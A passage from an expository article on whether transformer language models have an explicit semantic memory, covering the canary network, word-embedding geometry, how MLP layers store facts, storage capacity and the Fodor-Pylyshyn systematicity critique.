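# Explicit semantic memory and transformer language models: dense vectors, discrete units and compositional reasoning

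## What a semantic memory is, and what a transformer has instead

Semantic memory is memory for general facts and concepts, such as the fact that canaries are birds or the meaning of the word "castle". It differs from memory for events one has lived through, such as the afternoon a pet canary escaped. Since the 1960s, computer scientists have built semantic memories for machines as networks, with a separate unit for each concept and a labelled link for each fact. A transformer language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can answer questions about the same facts, but it stores information in billions of numbers, each of which contributes to many facts, rather than in a list. Some researchers think this is the wrong kind of memory for reliable reasoning. Others think that training rebuilds the old symbolic structure inside the numbers, and a third group thinks that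 graded, overlapping patterns serve the same purpose without that structure.

### The canary network

The term "semantic memory" goes back to the computer scientist Ross Quillian, who asked in a 1966 doctoral thesis how a machine might store the meanings of words. The psychologist Endel Tulving encountered the term at a 1971 conference in Pittsburgh, where three groups of speakers used it. Tulving recalled in 1987 that they did not seem to mean the kind of memory psychologists had studied since Hermann Ebbinghaus's work of 1885. In a chapter published in 1972, Tulving named that kind episodic memory, which covers personal events and their relations in time and space. Tulving defined semantic memory as organized knowledge of words and other symbols, their meanings and referents, the relations among them, and rules for manipulating them. According to EBSCO's encyclopedia entry *Semantic memory*,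 Tulving made the distinction to aid discussion and did not necessarily believe in two separate systems.

Quillian and the psychologist Allan Collins turned the idea into a testable model in 1969. Each concept in their network is a node. "Is a" links run upward from "canary" to "bird" and from "bird" to "animal", and other links attach properties to nodes. The network stores each property only once, at the highest node it applies to, so "can sing" is stored at "canary", "can fly" at "bird" and "has skin" at "animal". Exceptions are stored at lower nodes and override the properties above them, so the "ostrich" node has its own "can't fly".

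This saves a great deal of room and costs time. To check "A canary has skin", a search starts at "canary", finds nothing there about skin, climbs to "bird", finds nothing again, climbs to "animal" and stops. If people store knowledge in the same way, they should need longer for each link they climb. Collins and Quillian showed people short sentences, asked them to press one button for true and another for false, and timed them. *What Are Semantic Networks*, a textbook chapter, gives these approximate averages:

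| Sentence | Links to climb | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| A canary can sing | 0 | 1.30 |
| A canary can fly | 1 | 1.38 |
| A canary has skin | 2 | 1.47 |
| A canary is a canary | 0 | 1.00 |
| A canary is a bird | 1 | 1.17 |
| A canary is an animal | 2 | 1.23 |

Baylor University's laboratory manual *Semantic Memory and Lexical Decisions* reports that each level of the hierarchy adds about 75 milliseconds to response time. The only large exception is the first step in the category sentences, which adds 170 milliseconds. That step starts from "A canary is a canary", which a reader can confirm just by noticing the repeated word. Later experiments, including those in Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic's *Semantic Memory Redux*, are evidence against such a tidy hierarchy in human memory, but the network is still a clear design for a memory.

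Engineers still use the design. A modern knowledge graph, such as the one Google introduced for its search engine in 2012, holds facts as triples of subject, relation and object: (France, capital, Paris), or (canary, is a, bird). Climbing the links then becomes a rule that a program can apply to any triples of the right shape:

(x, is a, y) and (y, has, p) together give (x, has, p).

The rule derives (bird, has, skin) from (bird, is a, animal) and (animal, has, skin). Applying it again to this result and (canary, is a, bird) gives (canary, has, skin), a fact that nobody entered.

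### Five marks of an explicit memory

Much of the argument over transformers comes down to five properties. The first four are easy to see in the canary network.

1. Each concept and each fact has a unit of its own. One can point to the "canary" node, or to the link which records that canaries sing, and that unit has no other job.
2. The same unit serves however someone puts the question. The triple (France, capital, Paris) answers "What is the capital of France?" and, searched from the other end, "Which country has Paris as its capital?"
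3. One can change a single fact and its consequences follow. Suppose that a careless editor has entered (whale, is a, fish). Replace it with (whale, is a, mammal), and the whale loses its gills and gains lungs without further correction, because it had the gills only by inheritance.
4. A stored fact can serve as a step in an inference that follows a rule. Murphy and colleagues imagine a friend with a new kind of dog, a "muffelet". Whoever learns only that a muffelet is a dog can conclude that it has four legs and breathes, since the rule works the same for any x.
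5. The unit has a tie to the thing it means, so that "canary" is about canaries.

The network does not supply the fifth. *What Are Semantic Networks* describes a reader who looks up "dugong", finds "a herbivorous marine mammal", then looks up "herbivorous", "marine" and "mammal", and finds only more words to look up. A person can also go and see a dugong, but a node labelled "dugong" links only to other nodes. The missing connection is usually called grounding, and Tulving's definition already covered it in the phrase about what words refer to. A knowledge graph lacks grounding too, so its absence from a transformer is no reason to replace the transformer with a graph.

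In this debate, an explicit semantic memory is a store in which each concept or fact has its own unit that a program can find, change and use in inference. Psychologists use "explicit" differently, for memory that a person can consciously recall and put into words, which includes both episodic and semantic memory. Under the first definition, we can ask whether a language model has a unit for France without settling whether the model is conscious.

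### How a transformer works

A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A table stores an embedding for every token in the vocabulary. Each embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, with several thousand entries in a large model. The prompt "The capital of France is" becomes five vectors, one for each position. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, often dozens, and each layer has two parts.

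Attention moves information from one position to another. Each position has a "query", a "key" and a "value", all of which are vectors. To update a position, the model takes the dot product of its query with its own key and with the key of each earlier position, multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. The larger the sum, the more of the corresponding value the model copies into the position being updated. The last position, which at first represented only the word "is", can therefore take in information from "France" and "capital".

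The other part, the MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron), treats each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a large grid of weights, pushes most of the negative results to zero or close to it, and multiplies by a second grid. Neither part replaces the vector it works on. Each adds its output to what was there before:

$$h \leftarrow h + \text{attention output}, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \text{MLP}(h).$$

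So every position has a running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. It starts as the embedding of one token and ends as the basis for a guess about the next. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, write the last step as

$$P(y \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{emb}(x)^\top\, \mathrm{unemb}(y)\big).$$

Here emb(x) is the final vector for a text x such as "He is the", and unemb(y) is the vector for a candidate next token y such as "king". The model takes the dot product of emb(x) and unemb(y) for every token y in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these dot products into probabilities.

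Training begins with random weights and a very large body of text. The model predicts each next token, and an algorithm adjusts all the weights slightly to make the actual token more probable. Later stages of training, which teach the model to follow instructions or work through problems, adjust the same weights. No one enters facts at any stage; the model learns to continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris" because doing so improves its predictions of the text. Knowledge stored in the weights is called parametric knowledge, as opposed to information in the prompt.

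This design has no dedicated place for France or for the fact about its capital. A knowledge graph has the first four marks because its builders included them. If a transformer has any of them, it acquired them in training, and only experiments on trained models can show whether it did.

### Concepts as directions

Suppose a memory represents each concept with four numbers. A one-hot code gives every concept its own position: canary is (1, 0, 0, 0), robin is (0, 1, 0, 0), shark is (0, 0, 1, 0), and there is room for only one more. The code behaves much like a set of nodes, since changing the canary's number doesn't affect the robin. But the dot product of any two different concepts is zero, so the code doesn't capture that a canary is more like a robin than like a shark.

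A dense code spreads each concept over all four numbers. Take three patterns: (1, 1, 1, 1) for "animal", (1, 1, −1, −1) for "flies" and (1, −1, 1, −1) for "yellow". Then build the concepts by addition:

- robin = animal + flies = (2, 2, 0, 0)
- canary = animal + flies + yellow = (3, 1, 1, −1)
- shark = animal − flies = (0, 0, 2, 2)

No single number in these lists stands for "yellow", but the dot product of an animal's list with the "yellow" pattern, divided by four, is 1 for the canary and 0 for the robin. The lists also show similarity directly, since canary and robin have a dot product of 8 and canary and shark have one of 0. Adding "yellow" to the robin gives (3, 1, 1, −1), which is the canary. The drawback is that every number now helps encode several properties, so an error in the canary's first number disturbs the readings for "animal", "flies" and "yellow" together.

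The linear representation hypothesis claims that, roughly, trained networks represent each concept as a direction in vector space, and that a representation is a sum of these directions. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, write this as $h = \sum_i c_i$, where $h$ is the model's vector and each $c_i$ is the vector for one concept. The concept vectors need not be perpendicular, although they are in the example. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) describes a case where the vectors for "cat" and "happy" overlap, but both can still be recovered exactly as long as the vector that reads out "cat" is perpendicular to the one that represents "happy", and vice versa.

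The idea became well known through word embeddings. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" was close to the difference between those for "man" and "woman", so adding roughly the same vector leads from the male word to the female word in both pairs. This regularity is real but inconsistent. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a well-known set of embeddings, solved 75% of the analogies in an early test but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

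For transformers the evidence is similarly mixed. The strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, is false because researchers have found exceptions, such as models that lay out the days of the week in a circle. The weak form, that some features are directions, has a great deal of support, but Lee and colleagues point out that hardly anything could refute it. They want each claim tied to a particular model, layer, feature and set of test data, and a study of the board game Othello shows why. Neel Nanda and colleagues fitted linear probes, which are simple classifiers that look for a direction, to a small transformer trained on records of moves. Probes for black against white pieces were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes for "mine" against "yours" reached 99%. The transformer did represent the board as a set of directions, but not in the terms a human observer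 would have tried first.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ over which representations they count as the same. Even where a direction exists, it can drift from layer to layer or between languages, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026).

A fact relates one concept to another, so representing facts takes more than a direction for each concept. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work on triples such as (Miles Davis, plays, trumpet), which found that a single linear transformation could approximate reasonably well how a model gets from the subject and relation to the object. The paper itself fits linear transformations that map a concept to its parent, much as an "is a" link connects "canary"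 to "bird", with a separate transformation for each level and subject area. Whether a relation has this linear structure seems to depend on how often its terms occur together in text, whereas a triple in a knowledge graph has the same form regardless of frequency. In two models, Jack Merullo and colleagues found linear structure for frequent pairings such as country and capital, but not for rarer ones such as company and chief executive.

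A plain sum also loses order, which Zhang and McCoy illustrate with lists of digits. If the vector for 2, 1, 7 is just the sum of the vectors for 2, 1 and 7, it is identical to the vector for 2, 7, 1. Likewise, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same vector. To distinguish them, a model must also record which element fills which position, which is called binding.

Probes can find information that is present in a vector but that the model never uses. To learn what a component does, researchers interfere with it. In ablation, they switch the component off, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs, and run the model again. If the model now gets capital cities wrong and everything else right, it needed that component for capital cities. In patching, they record the activity inside the model on one prompt, such as "The capital of France is",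 and copy one piece of it into a run on another, such as "The capital of Italy is". If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the copied piece carried the information about which country the prompt named.

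## How overlapping vectors hold associations and facts

Supporters of all three positions largely agree on how a transformer comes to hold information about canaries or France. Counts of which words occur together explain why related words end up with similar vectors. These counts alone don't explain how the model holds facts, because knowing that Paris and Lyon are both associated with France does not settle which is the capital.

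### Similar vectors from word counts

In the 1950s linguists proposed that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. This idea, the distributional hypothesis, lets a program learn about meaning without a dictionary. The program goes through a large text and counts how often each word occurs within a few words of each other word. Raw counts are a poor guide, since "the" turns up near everything, so the program compares each count with what chance would produce. The usual measure is pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

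$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j) = \log \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}.$$

P(i, j) is the probability of finding words i and j together, and P(i)P(j) is what that probability would be if the two words occurred independently. Suppose that "canary", "robin" and "shark" are equally common in some text, and that by chance each would occur 10 times near "nest", 20 times near "sea" and 1,000 times near "the". With invented counts and logarithms to base 2, the vectors come out like this:

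| Word | Times near "nest" | Times near "sea" | Times near "the" | PMI vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| canary | 80 | 5 | 1,000 | (3, −2, 0) |
| robin | 160 | 10 | 1,000 | (4, −1, 0) |
| shark | 5 | 160 | 1,000 | (−1, 3, 0) |

"Canary" occurs near "nest" eight times as often as chance predicts, so its vector's entry for "nest" is 3, the base-2 logarithm of 8. The vector for "canary" has a dot product of 14 with the vector for "robin" and −9 with the vector for "shark". With raw counts, the dot products would be 1,012,850 and 1,001,200, which are close because nearly all of each comes from "the". "Canary" and "robin" get similar vectors even if no sentence mentions both.

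A real table has a row and a column for each of tens of thousands of words, and an embedding compresses a row into a few hundred numbers. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues explain in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) that word2vec and similar methods in effect keep the strongest patterns (the top eigenvectors) of a table very close to the PMI table. The dot product of two words' embeddings then approximates that table's entry for the pair.

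This compression can bring out structure that no sentence in the text spells out. Researchers had already found that language models arrange the months in a circle, and that a linear probe can read the latitude and longitude of cities from their vectors. Karkada and colleagues traced both findings to word counts. In Wikipedia, how often two months occur together depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. Any table with this symmetry has sine and cosine waves as its eigenvectors, and the strongest pair of waves completes one cycle a year. Month number t therefore gets the coordinates

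$$\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi t}{12},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi t}{12}\right),$$

which are twelve points on a circle. Weaker waves of higher frequency add ripples to it. Historical years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve, and for the 48 contiguous US states the strongest patterns vary slowly across the map, which is what makes coordinates easy to read off. The proofs cover only word embeddings, but the predicted shapes also matched the internal vectors of large language models.

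Karkada and colleagues still found the circle of months after deleting every count of two months appearing together from a Wikipedia table of 25,000 words. In the resulting 1,000-dimensional embeddings, the months were in the right order, with May left out of the plot. The order came from the months' associations with other words, such as "ski" with December and "beach" and "hurricane" with August. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore it, while number words such as "one" and "seventeen" did not help.

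A model has to combine associations to produce a fact. In *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified one-layer transformer in which a separate weight links each prompt token to each possible answer. They proved that training moves these weights towards values that depend on the logarithm of how often the token and answer occur together. The model answers by adding up each token's support for each candidate answer, and it gives little attention to tokens such as "the" that go with almost any answer. For example, "France" supports Paris and Lyon, and "capital" supports Paris and Rome, so only Paris gets support from both.

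### Looking up a fact in a grid of weights

Full-size transformers have a component that seems well suited to storing such links. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, trace the usual account to Mor Geva and colleagues, who in 2021 interpreted MLP layers as key-value memories. Each row of an MLP layer's first grid of weights is a key, and each key has a matching value in the second grid. The layer takes the dot product of the incoming vector h with every key, applies the function σ that removes most negative results, and adds up the values in proportion to what is left:

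$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot h)\, v_i.$$

If a key matches a vector that represents both "France" and "capital", and the key's value points towards "Paris", the layer has looked up the fact.

The arithmetic is easier without σ. A single grid W can then store n facts as

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i k_i^{\top}.$$

Each term is a full grid, whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th number of the value times the b-th number of the key. One can add a fact by adding its term and delete it by subtracting the same term, but every fact contributes to practically every entry. To look up the first fact, the model multiplies W by its key:

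$$W k_1 = v_1 (k_1 \cdot k_1) + \sum_{i \ge 2} v_i\,(k_i \cdot k_1).$$

If the keys have length 1, the first term is exactly the value we want. The rest is interference from other facts. Suppose W holds only two facts, the capitals of France and Italy, and their keys have a dot product of 0.6. Looking up France then returns the vector for Paris plus 0.6 times the vector for Rome. If the two answer vectors are perpendicular, Paris scores 1 and Rome scores 0.6. The result is a mixture, but the model can still pick the right answer as long as it scores highest.

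Perpendicular keys would avoid interference, but a space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 of them. Nichani, Lee and Bietti proved in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) that a grid can hold far more facts if the keys are random vectors that are nearly perpendicular. Two random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√d, or 1/64 for 4,096 dimensions. Looking up one fact therefore also adds in the value of every other fact, at about 1/64 of full strength and with a random sign. Because these contributions partly cancel, the noise grows only with the square root of the number of facts.

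With 100,000 facts in the grid, the noise is about five times as long as the correct value vector. The lookup still works because the noise points in no particular direction. Only about one sixty-fourth of its length falls along the vector for any given answer, so the typical error in a score is √n/4,096 for n facts. The wrong answer most likely to be mistaken for the correct one is the highest-scoring among n candidates, and its score is about √(2 ln n) times the typical error.

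| Facts in the grid | Length of the noise (correct value = 1) | Typical error in a score | Highest wrong score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.6 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 4.9 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 1,000,000 | 15.6 | 0.24 | 1.28 |

The right answer scores about 1, so the lookup is safe in the first two rows and usually fails in the third.

Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, found the exact limit for random vectors in very large spaces. A grid that returns every fact correctly exists if d² is greater than 2n ln n, but not if it is smaller. For 4,096 dimensions, the formula gives about 630,000 facts, about 150 times the number of perpendicular keys. The plain sum W is reliable only up to about 174,000 facts, because with so many lookups, a few have unusually bad noise. Barnfield and colleagues reach the full limit by setting aside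 a small block of dimensions to correct the lookups that would otherwise fail.

Training finds a more efficient solution than the plain sum. In *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026) used methods from statistical physics to arrive at the same limit, and found that the best weights lift each correct score just above the highest wrong ones. The plain sum gives some facts a much larger margin than they need and others too small a margin.

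A complete MLP layer can do better because the function between its two grids can make a true match between a vector and a key stand out from accidental overlaps. In the construction by Nichani and colleagues, the layer in effect raises each dot product to a power. When squared, a perfect match remains 1, while an accidental overlap of 1/64 shrinks to 1/4,096. The number of facts the layer can hold then grows nearly in proportion to its number of weights. Nichani and colleagues also proved that the attention weights can store facts, so facts need not be stored in the MLP layers.

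### More features than dimensions

The same tolerance for small overlaps lets a vector represent more features than it has numbers. Researchers call this superposition, a term that *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) credits to 2022 work by Nelson Elhage and colleagues. The earlier four-number code for canaries and sharks was dense but did not use superposition, because its three patterns were perpendicular. Four dimensions can hold at most four mutually perpendicular patterns, so a fifth would have caused interference.

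Interference does more harm when more features are active at once. A model might have directions for "canary", "tax law" and "written in Portuguese", but few texts involve all three, so the features that could interfere with reading any one of them are usually inactive.

How the model reads overlapping features also affects how accurately it recovers them. Suppose a single number carries two features that are rarely active together and never negative. The model can add the first feature to the number and subtract the second. It then reads the first by replacing negative values with zero, and the second by flipping the sign and doing the same. Both readings are right unless the two features are active together. According to Shi and colleagues, the error of such a readout approaches zero as the features become rarer, whereas a purely linear readout leaves at least half of the variation in each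 feature unexplained.

Shi and colleagues report a similar gap for longer vectors. A linear readout that works for every combination of active features needs a number of dimensions that grows nearly with the square of the number of features active at once. More elaborate methods, which search for the smallest set of features that could have produced the vector, need a number of dimensions that grows only in proportion to the number of active features, apart from a logarithmic factor. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to find the features in a trained model, also rely on only a few features being active at once. For some families of logical tasks, a network needs more width to compute the results than to store them.

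### From the name to the answer

The standard account of how a model completes the prompt "Miles Davis plays the" has three stages. First, attention in the early layers copies information about "Miles" to the position of "Davis", since "Davis" alone could be many people. MLP layers at that position then add attributes such as "musician", "American" and "trumpet" to the running vector. Finally, attention at the last position, guided by the word "plays", copies the matching attribute from the "Davis" position, and the model outputs "trumpet".

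Kevin Meng and colleagues provided much of the evidence for the second stage in 2022. They intervened inside models and found that the middle MLP layers mattered most for linking subjects to attributes. In 2023, Geva and colleagues traced the route from subject to answer. This route is common, but a model may have several routes to the same answer.

If the second stage is right, attributes should become easier to read from the subject's vector as it passes through the layers. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on five language models. For each relation, such as occupation or birthplace, they trained a linear probe to map the vector at the subject's last token to the output vector of the correct answer, then tested it on new subjects. The score was 1 divided by the correct answer's rank in the whole vocabulary, so first place scored 1 and second place 1/2. For people, the average score was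 0.44 at the input and 0.69 at the best layer, which was usually between half and four fifths of the way through the model. For films, the average at the best layer was 0.44.

The pattern held on facts people had compiled from Wikipedia and Wikidata. Among the facts that each of three models knew, the probes ranked the correct answer first 53–55% of the time, compared with 14–18% for always guessing the most common answer. This supports the idea that models encode a subject's attributes in its vector, though probes alone can't show that the models use them.

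### How much a model can hold

Researchers measure the capacity of a whole model in bits per parameter, where each parameter is one weight. One bit can specify one of two equally likely options. Specifying a university's founding year takes about 9 bits if there are about 500 equally likely years.

In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li made the best-known early estimate of how much factual knowledge a model can store. They trained models on artificial sets of facts, measured how much the models could recall, and found a limit of 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, which they estimated to be more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) uses a version of their test with made-up biographies that contain about 47.6 bits each,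 not counting the name, so 14 billion bits would cover nearly 300 million people.

Training must present each fact about 1,000 times for a model to store 2 bits per parameter. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that Allen-Zhu and Li found only 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures. They also found that rounding trained weights to 4 bits reduced capacity to about 0.7 bits per parameter.

Later studies found similar or higher capacities. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each weight with 32 bits of precision instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. These figures measure verbatim memory of strings, so they aren't directly comparable with the 2 bits per parameter for facts. *How Much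 Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports at least 2 bits per parameter for adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on top of an existing model.

Theorists have also narrowed the gap between how many facts trained MLP layers can store and how many layers with calculated weights can store. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) computed the weights of an MLP layer directly from a list of facts. Their layers needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than those of Nichani and colleagues. The new layers' size grew with the number of facts at the same rate as that of trained layers, which is the best possible rate for some sets of vectors. They also found that the more facts a layer packs into its weights, the harder it is for the rest of the transformer to use that layer.

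The limit shows up in commercial-scale models too. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked 93 models with published weights, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, 1,400 questions about facts of varying obscurity. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, which accounted for 91% of the variation. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. For reasoning and similar skills, by contrast, developers have halved the model size needed for a given level of performance every three and a half months, by one estimate. A method of reasoning can be shortened, but a model can't work out the founding year of an obscure museum from general principles, so it has to use some of its capacity to store it.

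### Facts in the arrangement of the vectors

In a key-value memory, the vectors for France and Paris can be arbitrary, because the weights hold the connection between them. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, call this associative memory and contrast it with geometric memory, in which the positions of the vectors encode the connections. If Φ(u) is the vector for item u, the simplest forms of the two give the link from u to v these scores:

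$$\text{associative: } \Phi(u)^{\top} W\, \Phi(v), \qquad \text{geometric: } \Phi(u) \cdot \Phi(v).$$

An experiment to tell them apart trained transformers to memorise a network in which many chains of nodes, all the same length, extend from a central hub. The training data contained the individual links and, for 75% of the chains, the outermost node paired with the node next to the hub. For the remaining chains, the model had to name the node next to the hub given only the outermost node. It had seen every link in those chains but never those two nodes paired.

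In an associative memory, the model would have to follow the chain inwards one link at a time, over as many as ten links. Training never rewards it for getting an intermediate link right, so it would have to learn the whole sequence of lookups at once. Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that this becomes exponentially harder to learn as the chain gets longer, and models whose embeddings they froze at random values failed. When the embeddings could change, accuracy reached up to 100% on networks of up to 50,000 nodes. The trained vectors for the two ends of a spoke lay close together, so the model could choose the hub's neighbour whose vector was nearest to that of the outermost node. When the prompt contained a small network of the same shape instead, the model did no better than chance.

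The geometry is surprising because a lookup table fits the single links equally well and is faster to learn. On very small networks, a lookup table formed in two training steps, while a geometric memory took about 100. Yet vectors on the same spoke moved closer together even when the training data contained only single links. Noroozizadeh and colleagues have no full explanation for transformers, but in a simpler model they traced the effect to the strongest eigenvectors of the network of links, much as eigenvectors of the word table place the months in a circle. In both cases, two items can end up close without ever appearing together.

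Retrieval from a geometric memory is approximate, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues expect that such a memory may also be harder to edit and may produce connections that no one taught the model. Their evidence comes from artificial networks. They describe results so far as mixed for comparable tasks in ordinary language, such as questions that join two stored facts.

Ravfogel and colleagues extended the idea to facts with several relations. In their mathematical construction, a subject's vector contains the answers for all of its relations. France's vector, for example, would include separate components for Paris as its capital, French as its language and Europe as its continent. The MLP layer selects the component that matches the relation in the prompt, and stores none of the facts itself.

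With N subjects and R relations, this design needs vectors of 6R log N + 1 dimensions, and the width of the MLP layer also grows with R log N. Doubling the number of subjects therefore adds a fixed number of dimensions. However, the embedding table still has a row for every subject, and the total number of parameters is about the same as in an associative memory. The design stores the facts in the embedding table instead of the MLP layer, and a model can fetch a row from that table with little computation.

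Small transformers learned this kind of solution on their own. Ravfogel and colleagues trained them on random facts about 4,096 subjects. With 16 relations, models with trainable embeddings reached perfect recall at 128 dimensions, while models with frozen random embeddings needed 512. In the most direct test of the mechanism, the researchers froze a trained MLP layer, made up a new set of facts, and calculated subject vectors to encode them. The old layer answered many questions about the new facts correctly without further training, which a lookup table for the old facts could not have done.

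In 78–84% of their errors, models with too few dimensions gave a true attribute of the right subject but for the wrong relation, such as giving France's language instead of its capital. At equal accuracy, this kind of mistake made up 84% of errors in models with trainable embeddings and 39% in models with frozen ones, so the pattern of errors can help reveal which kind of memory a model uses.

In an associative memory, the capital of France is a term in the weights, separate from the vectors for France and Paris. In a geometric memory, it is part of the vector for France, so the fact can't be changed without also changing the concept. Large language models may well combine the two. Attributes are easier to read in the middle layers than at the input, so earlier MLP layers could look them up and add them to the subject's vector, and later layers could select the one needed to answer the prompt.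 However, Ravfogel and colleagues' evidence for this geometry in pretrained models comes only from probes, whereas in the small models they changed the vectors and saw the answers change.

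## The case that dense vectors are the wrong kind of memory

Critics objected to storing knowledge in dense vectors decades before transformers existed. They argue that a vector has no separate parts that a rule could pick out and reuse elsewhere, though most accept that overlapping vectors can hold a great many facts.

### The argument from systematicity

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn gave the best-known version in 1988, when psychologists had begun to model thinking with small neural networks. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, were writing about the human mind. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

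1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. Systematicity requires representations built from parts that keep their identity. The same symbol for John occurs in both thoughts, and mental processes respond to how the symbols are arranged.
3. A network of associations has no such parts. Its units only excite or inhibit one another.
4. Engineers can wire up a network so that it does have such parts, but then they have built a symbol system out of network units.

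*Systematicity redux* argues that neural networks either fail to explain thought or explain it without offering an alternative to symbols.

Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two machines that infer A from "A and B". In the first, a node labelled "A&B" excites a node labelled "A". The labels are only for the reader, and swapping them would not change how the machine runs. The second machine writes expressions on a tape and follows the rule that whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears, it writes P. Since "A&B" literally contains "A", the same rule works for "C&D" and for any longer expression of that form. The first machine would need new nodes for each case.

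By this standard, Collins and Quillian's canary network is a symbol system, because a program reads the labels on its links and follows only those marked "is a". A dense vector for "canary" is not one, even if it has a "yellow" component. Fodor and Pylyshyn discuss a similar case, a representation of a cup that includes the feature "has a handle". The feature records something true of cups, whereas "Mary" is literally a part of the sentence "John loves Mary".

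The argument has weak points. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that researchers had already often tried to build structured representations in networks, so structure could not be the main disagreement. Symbols also don't guarantee systematicity, since a programmer could write a symbol system that accepts "John loves Mary" and rejects "Mary loves John".

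The argument also changes when it is applied to language models. People may be systematic, but we have to measure whether a given model is. The dilemma is also much weaker, because a network that turns out to implement symbols is a problem for a psychologist looking for an alternative to them, but an engineer who wants a reliable memory would welcome it.

### The binding problem

Suppose that the vector for "cats" is (3, 1), "chase" is (0, 4) and "dogs" is (1, 2), and that a sentence is the sum of its words:

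- cats chase dogs = (3, 1) + (0, 4) + (1, 2) = (4, 7)
- dogs chase cats = (1, 2) + (0, 4) + (3, 1) = (4, 7)

Adding a vector for each position doesn't help. If the first word gets an extra (1, 0), the second (2, 0) and the third (3, 0), both sentences still add up to (10, 7), because each total includes the same three position vectors.

What does help is to transform a word according to its role before adding it. Suppose we reverse the two numbers of whatever is being chased:

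- cats chase dogs = (3, 1) + (0, 4) + (2, 1) = (5, 6)
- dogs chase cats = (1, 2) + (0, 4) + (1, 3) = (2, 9)

Tensor products, the standard answer to the binding problem, are a more general version of this. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) uses them to describe trained networks.

Marking each name's role isn't enough once a sentence has two clauses. Fodor and Pylyshyn give the example of the belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally. A list of features would contain John and Bill as agents, Mary and Sally as the people acted on, and both verbs. But the belief that John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally has the same list. One could add a feature for each whole combination, such as "John as the one who loves Mary". With 1,000 names and 100 verbs, that takes 100 million features, compared with 2,100 for the verbs and the names in two roles. Longer sentences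 would require far more. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.

Transformers avoid the simplest form of the problem because they keep a separate running vector for each position instead of adding all the vectors in a sentence into one. Designers usually supply information about word order too. Attention transforms each vector before copying it, so "cats" can be recorded differently as the chaser than as the chased. This is similar to the effect of reversing the numbers. In the sentence about John and Bill, the vector at "Mary" can record the loving and the vector at "Sally" can record the hating.

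Critics still see two problems. A symbolic rule for "x chases y" treats every x and y alike, including new names, but a transformer has to learn from examples how to keep the chaser and the chased apart, and nothing in its design makes it do this equally well for all words. The separate positions also exist only while the model is processing a text. Training stores a fact by changing weights that many other facts share.

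### Variables and records of individuals

The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued for decades that networks need a way to handle unfamiliar cases. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Marcus divided the symbolic view of the mind into separate claims. Its opening chapter, *Cognitive Architecture*, gives three, any of which could be true without the others:

- The mind represents relations between variables, which are placeholders for any member of a category. Someone can know that ducks like to swim without storing it separately for Daffy and Donald.
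- The mind builds structured representations, so it can tell the book that is on the table from the table that is on the book.
- The mind distinguishes individuals from kinds, such as Felix from cats in general.

Marcus's position is more moderate than Fodor and Pylyshyn's. He accepts that any multilayer perceptron can in principle represent relations between variables, but holds that only some do and that only some can learn rules from limited data. Experiments can therefore determine whether a particular trained network does either.

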